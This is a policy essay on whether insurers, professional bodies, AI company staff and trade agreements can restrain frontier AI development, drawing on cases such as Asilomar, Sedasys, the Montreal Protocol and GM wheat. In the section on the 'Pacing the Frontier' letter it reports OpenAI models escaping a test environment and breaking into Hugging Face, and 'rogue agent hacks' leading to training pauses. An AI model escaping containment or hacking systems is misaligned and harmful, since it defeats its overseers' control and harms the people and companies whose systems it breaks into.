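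Even so, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is worried about the gap. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), he proposes four government measures to strengthen the AI insurance market, which he believes would speed up adoption. If he is right about the danger, private insurers are already restraining AI deployment, though no legislature has decided that they should. Congress was asked to help with nuclear insurance in 1957 for much the same reason.

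### Whether exclusions reach frontier developers

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Suppose a small accounting firm lets an AI model draft its clients' tax returns, and a mistake costs a client $500,000. If the firm's insurer has excluded AI, the firm may have to pay the whole sum and could close. To reduce that risk, it might check every return, buy a separate AI policy or stop using the model. PYMNTS reports that small and medium-sized firms are the most exposed, often because they have no specialised cover.

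A frontier developer can absorb such losses. The largest AI policies on that market pay $50 million, which Anthropic took in about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, so it has little use for a policy that small, and losing one would not change its plans. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement did not stop it either, although its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

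In a prospectus published on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. Anthropic also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

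Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company might be uninsured against a catastrophe. This is weak evidence that Anthropic expects one, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding any. The reaction of investors is more informative, since they bought the company's shares in record amounts less than four weeks after reading the warning.

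General Electric and Westinghouse faced a similar insurance gap in 1957 and refused to continue with reactors without help. They could abandon reactors and still have a large business, but Anthropic has little to sell except AI. Its shareholders also cannot lose more than they paid for their shares, however large the disaster. On this reasoning, Alphabet and Microsoft should worry more than Anthropic about an uninsured catastrophe because they have far more to lose outside AI, yet both are spending heavily on AI.

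Exclusions could still affect developers indirectly. A business that loses its AI cover may ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to pay the business's losses if the model causes harm. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit. Each one shifts losses from customers back to the developer, which raises λ in the builder's formula. If customers stopped using AI instead, the technology's value would fall, but nothing reported so far suggests a drop near the 40% that would cancel the builder's gain in the running example.

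Insurance exclusions could also affect AI developers through their directors. A developer can pay its directors' legal costs while it is solvent, but if a disaster bankrupted the company, they would depend on their insurance. An exclusion like Berkley's would then put their own savings at risk. Sellers notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance. The company can easily afford a higher premium, but directors who could get no cover for AI at any price might vote more cautiously or resign.

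Smaller developers are easier to restrain. Trout points out that general liability and cyber policies are practically a requirement for selling to large businesses. A start-up doesn't have billions of its own to offer instead. If insurers add AI exclusions to those policies, some start-ups could lose customers to the frontier developers. That would slow the start-ups and might even help the frontier developers by reducing competition.

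The new exclusions probably give lenders little reason to restrain the giants, even though many data centres are built with borrowed money. Lenders usually require insurance for the building and its chips, while the exclusions concern harm that AI does to other people. An insurer can refuse to cover a model's mistakes and still insure the data centre against fire.

Insurers' refusal to cover catastrophes would stop a frontier developer only if someone with power over the company required that cover. Investors have not required it, and customers care more about their own losses than about those of strangers. A government could require it, as Trout proposes. If insurers then refused to sell the policies, legislators would have to choose, as Congress did in 1957, between letting the work stop and having the government carry the risk.

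## Professional bodies and the norms of scientists

A profession can restrain a company by influencing the people it needs, whereas liability and insurance affect its finances. If none of those people will build or use a product, the company cannot sell it. Doctors and scientists have opposed several technologies that promised large benefits. Work on one resumed within months, while another has never had a large outdoor test.

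### Licences, standards and esteem

A profession's strongest power is licensing, or control over who may practise. Licensing needs legal backing, because otherwise unlicensed people could do the same work. In the United States, state boards license doctors, while the American Medical Association, a private society, cannot stop anyone from practising.

A professional society can also set standards by publishing guidance on good practice. It does not need a statute to do this, but the guidance has little force until others adopt it. A hospital may write it into its rules, an insurer may refuse to pay for treatment that does not follow it, and a court may use it to judge whether a doctor was careless.

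Scientists don't need a law to withhold esteem, funding or publication. A journal can reject a paper, and colleagues can refuse to work with its author. These sanctions affect only people who want what is being withheld, and the largest research funder is often a government.

American antitrust law limits what a profession can do on its own. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1978, holding that a profession may not restrain competition on the ground that competition is unsafe. In 2015 the Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the board's members were practising dentists, and the state did not actively supervise them.

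### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after other biologists objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. No law required this, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

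The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed rules in June 1976. Researchers who broke them could lose their grants. Private companies did not have to follow the rules, though most said they would. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. As evidence grew that the weakened bacteria were safe, the NIH began to relax its rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special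 precautions.

The rules influenced who won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Genentech, a start-up founded in 1976, worked with scientists who assembled the gene from chemicals, and the strictest rules did not apply to synthetic genes. A rival Harvard team wanted to copy the natural gene, so it had to use a high-security military laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech's method succeeded in 1978, and regulators approved the insulin in 1982. In 2009 the Swiss drug company Roche paid about $47 billion for the 44% of Genentech it did not already own.

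Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop promising work, at least briefly. It is weaker evidence that they can give up a lot of money, because there was no industry yet when they stopped in 1974, and they mainly risked losing some research time. They had also always meant to resume.

### The sedation machine that failed to sell

Sedasys was a machine from Johnson & Johnson that sedated patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It gave them propofol, a drug that takes effect and wears off quickly but can stop breathing. The machine tracked breathing, blood oxygen and heartbeat. It also prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset, and it cut the dose if the patient responded too slowly or the oxygen level fell.

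The Sedasys sedation machine threatened anaesthesiologists' income. It cost about $150 a procedure, while an anaesthesiologist could cost up to $2,000. The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed it, arguing that a machine could not rescue a patient who slipped into deeper sedation than planned. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the machine in 2010, although the agency's own advisers had voted in favour. In 2013 the FDA approved it, but only for healthy adults and only with someone trained in anaesthesia immediately available.

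Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, citing poor sales. The company was cutting costs across its device business at the time, and only a handful of hospitals had adopted the machine.

The profession's opposition probably contributed. The FDA's conditions excluded sicker patients and reduced the savings by requiring hospitals to keep an expert nearby. But the machine was also commercially weak because it gave only light to moderate sedation, and many doctors and patients preferred deep sedation.

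The way insurers pay for sedation may have mattered as much. To use invented figures, suppose an insurer pays a clinic $500 for an anaesthesiologist whose time costs the clinic $300, leaving a profit of $200. If the clinic switches to a machine that costs $150 per patient and cannot bill for it separately, it loses $150 on each patient and is $350 worse off. Sedation now costs $150 less to provide, but the clinic has no reason to switch because the insurer gets all of the saving. A cheaper product can fail in this way without any organised resistance.

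The evidence does not show whether opposition or weak demand was decisive. Opposition delayed and narrowed the product, and weak demand then made it easy for a large company to abandon it.

### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. An ordinary vaccine trial needs tens of thousands of people, because researchers must wait for some of them to catch the disease by chance.

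AI Impacts estimates that using challenge trials against COVID-19 would have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives and trillions of dollars. A study described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimates that the trials would have brought vaccine approval forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 years of life for each month, or up to 5.76 million in total.

No professional body banned human challenge trials for Covid-19. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) traces what each institution decided. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they had no plans to run a challenge trial. Johnson & Johnson paid for a strain of the virus in case too few people were catching the disease for an ordinary trial to work. Officials at the NIH were sceptical from the start, but they too ordered a strain and a trial plan as a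 last resort. Only Britain went ahead, with £33.6 million of government money, and doctors infected the first volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines.

The estimated risk to volunteers fell as data improved. Early figures from China suggested that 0.03% of infected young people would die, which would mean a 14% chance of at least one death in a trial of 500 volunteers. By the time the British team sought approval, the estimate for a healthy 30-year-old was 1 in 250,000, which lowers that chance to 0.2%.

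AI Impacts blames the delay on the committees that must approve research on people, which the United States has required since 1974. It explains that regulators are blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, but get little credit for lives saved and no blame for rejecting a trial. That incentive is real, but Rosenheck's chronology points to a simpler cause, the time needed to prepare. Moderna and Pfizer started their large trials on July 27, 2020, and had results in November, while the British challenge trial took about ten months to prepare. It could have produced results before the ordinary trials only if someone had started much earlier or had a method ready.

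The vaccine makers also had little to gain. Governments wanted the vaccine whenever it came, so a company would have sold about as many doses a month or two later. But a volunteer's death could have damaged the company's reputation for years.

Any reluctance scientists had about deliberately infecting volunteers has weakened. MUSICC, a research consortium led by Imperial College London with European Union funding, began recruiting for its second COVID-19 challenge study in August 2026. A month later, researchers in Montreal and Halifax were infecting volunteers with influenza, as Chin (2026) reports in *A Canadian first*.

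### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the Earth, usually by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Most of that value would go to people who had not paid for it. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain around $10 billion a year on net, which is at most 1% of the global benefit. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with dykes. An oil company might keep its market for longer, but it could lose customers in a backlash.

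Climate scientists held geoengineering back at the research stage through an unwritten taboo. Until 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on it. That year the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo by arguing in a leading climate journal for taking geoengineering seriously. The taboo weakened soon after, and by 2009 the annual count had passed 50.

Outdoor experiments have been harder to start. British researchers cancelled a test with a balloon and hose in 2012, amid public opposition and a dispute over a patent. A Harvard team planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden, but the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the university ended the project in 2024. AI Impacts describes a circular problem in which governments will not use the method without evidence that it is safe, and opponents block the experiments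 that could provide that evidence.

Opposition explains the lack of research better than the lack of deployment. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology. It would work within months or years, and the worst effects of warming are still to come, so a government loses little by waiting.

The refusal is now less firm. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes growing interest in geoengineering as an emergency remedy. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. Another start-up, Make Sunsets, has released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide despite criticism from scientists, according to Naked Capitalism's *Amid Efforts to Cool the Planet, Solar Geoengineering Draws Heated Debate*. The amounts are far too small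 to affect the climate, but the founder didn't need a grant or a journal, so scientists had little leverage over him. Meanwhile, Tennessee and Florida have turned the norm into law by banning the practice.

### What each case achieved

| | Recombinant DNA | Sedasys | Challenge trials | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured value | Small in 1974, before there was an industry | Doubtful, since few hospitals were buying | Small for vaccine makers | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
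| Cause | Clearly the scientists' agreement | Opposition and weak demand | Mostly the speed of ordinary trials | Opposition for research, less clearly for deployment |
| Substitute | None for many experiments | Anaesthesiologists, or older sedatives | Ordinary trials | Cutting emissions, at a higher cost |
| Duration and leakage | Seven months, then several years of strict rules | Permanent for this product | About a year, until Britain went ahead | Decades, with tiny releases by one start-up |
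| Effect | Short delay, then redirected | Helped to stop one product | At most a delay | Stopped so far |

None of the four cases passes every test. Geoengineering comes closest, because the restraint has lasted and a few countries could have gained billions, but no company was giving up regular revenue. Scientists' norms were strongest before anyone had a product to sell, when most people able to do the work depended on public grants and their peers' good opinion.

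Korzekwa doubts that a taboo could work on frontier AI because the field already has so much published research and so many established careers. Developers also pay for their own research and do not need a journal's approval to sell a model.

### Why AI developers need no licence

No American state requires a licence to train an AI model. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but most programmers never needed the licence. A national licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013, but only 81 candidates took it before the organisers dropped it in 2019.

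The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field was too immature for a licence to guarantee safe work. Its code of ethics asks members to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. The heaviest penalty for breaking the code is expulsion, and an expelled member can still work for any developer willing to hire them.

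The society's standards could still matter in court as evidence of what a careful developer would do. But a general demand for care would help a jury much less than a specific rule, such as a hospital's rule on who may give propofol.

A legislature could license people who train frontier models, but it would first have to define the work. A data centre used for training is much harder to recognise than a nuclear power station, and Korzekwa points out that outsiders may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine.

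### Doctors and lawyers as gatekeepers

The licensed professions have more power over the use of AI in their own fields. In 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have an AI model advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder gave up the plan after state bar officials warned that he could face prosecution for practising law without a licence.

Several restrictions now in force leave the final decision to a licensed person:

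- Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but cannot let it make treatment decisions.
- In California, a health insurer cannot let AI alone decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary. The California Medical Association sponsored the law, which took effect in 2025.
- The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance tells lawyers to check what AI produces and protect clients' secrets. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, so some of them would earn less by working faster.

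These measures restrict deployment but not development. They also change what developers sell, since a developer can sell a doctor an AI assistant even where the law forbids selling patients a replacement for the doctor.

States can also loosen such rules. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot scheme in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The American Medical Association warned about the risk to patients, but the state held the power to license.

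In the running example, the professions would have to cut AI's total value by 40% to cancel the builder's gain. Medicine and law are large markets, but doctors and lawyers are still buying AI to take notes and search documents. Programmers, who are among the heaviest users of frontier models, don't need a professional body's permission to use them. The professions might reduce the revenue that pays for development, but probably not by enough to stop it.

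### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI researchers have come closest to acting as a profession in an open letter published on July 28, 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to control them. It also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

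The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that many signers he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than pause now.

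The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

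| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

The staff numbers presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed may be higher. Mowshowitz notes that senior people signed at a much higher rate, and that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

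Signers disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the wording was too soft.

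Berg and his colleagues had stopped their own experiments before asking others to stop. The signers of the 2026 letter promised nothing about their own work and did not threaten to withhold it, so the letter did not itself restrain anything. It is still good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of restraint.

### What followed the letter

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and within weeks both had disclosed that they had temporarily paused some of their training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. The security incidents are a likelier cause. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios, 2026).

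The letter's influence is easier to see in what politicians and executives proposed. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws told developers that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A week later, Amodei (2026) borrowed the letter's title for a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step, which Anthropic committed to immediately, is to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the third is an agreement with authoritarian governments.

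Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help. A court following the 1978 engineers' case might treat an agreement between competing developers to release models more slowly as a restraint of trade, even if the developers sincerely believed that racing was dangerous.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace by the end of September 12, the day the plan became news. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This limit is modest because researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime.

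Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and about to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it down. Anaesthesiologists had a similar conflict of interest over Sedasys. A group that stands to gain from restraint may still be right about the danger, but outsiders have good reason to want its claims checked.

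### How much leverage staff have

Besides signing letters, staff could resign or threaten to. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a company that lost many of them at once would struggle to replace them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

In that episode, staff also used their leverage to force the return of a chief executive who favoured rapid growth, while a pending share sale promised many of them a great deal of money. An employee who owns 0.001% of a company worth $1.5 trillion has $15 million in shares, and would lose $1.5 million if a long delay cut the company's value by a tenth. Employees who have already sold or given away their shares are freer to object.

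In 2018, Google's staff had more success redirecting work. About 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed what one employer did for several years but had little effect on whether the military got the technology.

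A developer can also replace people who leave. The 546 signers at Anthropic make up about a tenth of its staff. If they all resigned, the company could promote others or hire from its rivals. A walkout would work better if it included most of the few people who know how to run the largest training jobs, and if their peers at other companies refused to replace them.

AI may weaken this leverage further. According to Nolan, Anthropic published research in June 2026 showing that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to the company's codebase. If people do all of a developer's research and a fifth of them refuse to work, the developer loses about 20% of its output. If AI does three-quarters of the research, the same refusal reduces output by only 5%, assuming the refusers' work goes undone.

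The simple sum could be misleading if AI does most of the research but people must still choose the experiments or approve a training run. Output would then depend on a small group whom the models could not replace, and the work could stop if that group refused to take part. If AI learns to do those jobs too, a developer could continue without those people.

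## Trade agreements and export controls

Even a developer that no longer needed most of its researchers would need foreign chips and customers. Governments decide what crosses their borders, so they can close a market to a technology or cut off an input its developers need. They can also penalise countries that refuse to adopt similar restrictions, so that those countries do not gain by hosting development restricted elsewhere.

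A single state can impose a trade measure within hours, but foreign suppliers may replace whatever it withholds. An agreement between states can cover nearly all suppliers, but it usually takes years to negotiate, and each state would prefer the others to bear the cost.

### Penalties for staying outside an agreement

Treaties often include rules on how members should treat countries that have not joined. According to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), the most common rules are that members should encourage non-members to join or restrict trade with non-members that do not meet the treaty's requirements.

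Suppose a treaty bans a cheap chemical, and switching to a substitute would cost a country 10 a year. Without a penalty, the country does better by staying outside. Now suppose members and outsiders stop trading the chemical, and goods that contain it, with each other. The country's trade in these goods, with members and outsiders combined, is worth 40 a year. It would lose the part with members if it stayed outside, or lose the part with outsiders and pay for the substitute if it joined.

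| Members' share of the trade | Loss from staying outside | Loss from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 40 | Stay outside |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | Stay outside |
| 62.5% | 25 | 25 | Either |
| 90% | 36 | 14 | Join |

If members account for less than half of the trade, the ban makes joining even less attractive than without one. Between 50% and 62.5%, the ban makes joining more attractive, but not by enough to cover the cost of the substitute. Above 62.5%, the country is better off joining, and every new member makes staying outside more expensive for the rest. Such an agreement therefore needs some large traders at the start.

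### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays, blew bubbles into foam and cleaned electronic parts. They were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

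By 1987 American companies were selling more than $500 million of CFCs a year, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Goods and services that involved CFCs were worth $28 billion a year, and users had installed more than $128 billion of equipment that needed CFCs. Industries insisted that no affordable alternative existed.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Wealthy members agreed to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. In 1990 members decided to end production by 2000, and in 1992 wealthy countries brought that forward to the end of 1995, with small exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010, and wealthy ones paid into a fund to help them.

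Seattle Central College's *US Production of Group I CFCs* gives United Nations figures for American output, in tonnes weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys.

| Year | US production |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 311,021 |
| 1989 | 320,436 |
| 1990 | 199,697 |
| 1993 | 127,712 |
| 1995 | 34,728 |
| 1996 | 676 |
| 1998 | 243 |

CFC production fell by 99.9% in 12 years. American law contributed, since Congress taxed CFCs and President George H. W. Bush announced the 1995 deadline for the United States before other countries had agreed to it.

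*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, restricts trade with countries that have not joined the treaty. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members from January 1, 1990, and exports to them from January 1, 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs and stop importing those products from non-members. They promised not to subsidise, finance or insure exports of equipment that would help a non-member make CFCs. A non-member could still trade if the members found that it was following the treaty's rules.

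Members also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. These goods are harder to check than refrigerators containing CFCs, because a customs officer cannot easily tell how a circuit board was cleaned.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, opposed regulation for more than a decade before it supported the Montreal Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the change largely to DuPont's commercial interests.

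The company had about half of America's CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but most European governments did not. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had more factories than they needed. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade.

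DuPont had identified several substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but they were either toxic or expensive. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale. No single company could create a market for the substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. Managers also expected strict American regulation if the company did nothing. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits, which would bind its European rivals as well.

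The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs and to face less competition. In a hypothetical example, a producer that sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne with a 5% profit margin makes $5,000. If a treaty forces customers to switch, and they buy only 40 tonnes of a substitute at $7,000 a tonne, a producer with a 10% margin makes $28,000. Customers could afford the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

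DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Its executives attributed the decision to the science alone, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect made it in 1986. DuPont gained less than it had hoped, because electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or stopped cleaning circuit boards, and Congress also restricted some of the substitutes.

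CFCs are a weak case on the captured value test because their largest producer gave up a business with thin profits and expected to replace it with a better one. The case is better evidence that an agreement can redirect an industry. It also complicates the objection that restraint works only where good substitutes exist. Governments signed the treaty before affordable substitutes were on sale, and the prospect of a phase-out gave companies a reason to develop them. The OECD cites case studies in which many American industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted.

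### What the trade ban contributed

The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* credits the ban with removing the competitive advantage of staying outside the treaty. It is hard to measure how many countries joined for that reason, because so few incurred the penalty that there is little evidence of its effect. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty often cite the trade measures as a reason. Money and extra time to comply also attracted developing countries.

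Even universal membership did not prevent leakage. In May 2018 Cooling Post, a refrigeration trade publication, reported an unexplained rise in emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned chemicals. By July investigators had found that its illegal production and use were common in China, and in August the Chinese authorities announced a crackdown. Emissions then fell. Scientists noticed the cheating because CFCs escape into the air and winds spread them around the world, where monitoring stations can measure them.

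### Why Monsanto withdrew its wheat

Foreign buyers helped keep genetically modified wheat off American farms without any treaty. Monsanto began developing Roundup Ready wheat in 1997. It tolerated the company's weedkiller, so farmers could spray a field without killing the crop. Monsanto said the wheat could raise yields by 5% to 15%.

GM Watch's *USDA world survey shows widespread opposition to GM wheat* describes a US Department of Agriculture survey that Reuters obtained in March 2004. Some large importers said they would refuse genetically modified wheat. Japan and South Korea indicated they might refuse even ordinary wheat from a country that had approved one modified variety. Grain from many farms mixes in elevators, trains and ships, so a buyer who wants no modified wheat may find it easier to avoid the whole country.

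The economist Robert Wisner estimated that the new genetically modified wheat would put a quarter of US exports of hard red spring and durum wheat at risk and cut prices by about a third. He repeated that estimate in a 2006 update, according to GM Watch's *Genetically modified wheat still shunned* (2006). Wisner wrote it for farm groups that opposed the wheat, so the estimate may be high.

If he was right, the farmers' position was awkward. Suppose an acre of ordinary wheat earns $100, the new variety yields 10% more, and approving it cuts the price by a third.

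| | Farmer plants ordinary wheat | Farmer plants modified wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Government has not approved it | $100 | Not possible |
| Government has approved it and buyers have reacted | $67 | $73 |

Once the new wheat was approved, each farmer would do better by planting it, but all of them would be worse off than before. They could avoid this only by keeping the wheat off the market.

Monsanto shelved its Roundup Ready wheat on May 10, 2004. In its announcement, reproduced in GM Watch's *Monsanto drop GM wheat!* (2004), the company said that farmers in the United States and Canada were planting nearly 25% less spring wheat than in 1997 and that the wheat industry was not united behind the product. It did not mention foreign buyers. By June, Monsanto had withdrawn its applications to regulators, according to U.S. Wheat Associates' *Monsanto Withdraws Roundup Ready Wheat Regulatory Submissions*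 (2004).

In *Rejecting New Technology*, Berwald, Carter and Gruère (2006) blamed Canada's strict rules on new wheat varieties for keeping Monsanto's genetically modified wheat off the North American market. Monsanto had promised American growers that it would launch the wheat in both countries at once or not at all, so the Canadian rules also blocked it in the United States. Berwald and colleagues concluded that North America gave up substantial economic gains.

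These explanations overlap, since fear of losing exports did much to divide the industry. The Canadian Wheat Board, which then sold western Canada's wheat abroad, opposed the new variety because of that fear. Monsanto also had little to lose. It had spent less than $5 million on wheat that year, under 1% of its research budget, and could earn more from maize, cotton and soybeans. Buyers would have found it harder to stop a product worth billions to the company.

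### Argentina waits for its customers

Argentina later gave a foreign government this kind of veto openly. The Argentine company Bioceres had developed HB4 wheat, which tolerates a weedkiller and has a sunflower gene that helps it survive drought. In October 2020 Argentina approved it for commercial growing on condition that Brazil first agreed to import it, as EcoAméricas' *Argentina hoping way now clear to sell GM wheat* (2021) reports. Brazil was buying nearly half of Argentina's wheat exports. Its biosafety commission gave its approval on November 11, 2021, so the condition delayed normal sales for about a year, which Bioceres used to grow seed.

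Brazil approved cultivation of HB4 wheat in 2023, according to AgbioInvestor's *Bioceres Gains Brazil Approval for HB4 Wheat* (2023). Bioceres became the first company to sell genetically modified wheat seed, and AgWeb's *Argentine Company First to Sell GM Wheat Seeds* cites the company's claim that the wheat yields about 20% more than a conventional variety in a drought. Bioceres still had trouble expanding. Its chief executive said that planting beyond closely controlled fields, where farmers keep the wheat separate from other grain, would require more patience, according to UkrAgroConsult's *GMO Wheat Developer Plunges Most in Two Years Amid Setbacks*.

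The United States approved HB4 wheat for cultivation in August 2024, two decades after Monsanto withdrew. The Western Producer's *Genetically modified wheat gets closer to reality in U.S.* (2025) gave 2029 or 2030 as the earliest likely date for American farmers to plant it, partly because breeders must first adapt it to local conditions and export markets must approve it.

Argentina still uses the same kind of condition. In November 2026 it authorised a soybean that tolerates two weedkillers and resists caterpillars, but nobody can sell it until the European Union approves it too, as Infocampo's *Biotecnología* (2026) reports.

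Foreign buyers would find it harder to veto an AI model in this way, because a developer can offer it in some countries and not others. When Meta was unsure about European rules in 2024, it withheld a new model from the European Union and released it elsewhere. If an importer refuses American wheat, the price of that wheat may fall everywhere. A country that refuses a model mostly gives up its own access, and the developer can carry on without that country's revenue.

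### Machines and software that escaped

Britain tried to keep its textile technology at home during the Industrial Revolution. A 1719 law discouraged skilled workers from emigrating, and from 1774 Parliament banned exports of a growing list of textile tools and machines. But workers could memorize designs. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Other British mechanics built machines in Belgium and France.

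Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers emigrating in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. The bans failed to preserve a British monopoly, though they may have delayed competitors. Slater's mill opened almost 20 years after Richard Arkwright's first water-powered mill in England, but war and America's shortage of capital and skilled workers could also explain much of that gap.

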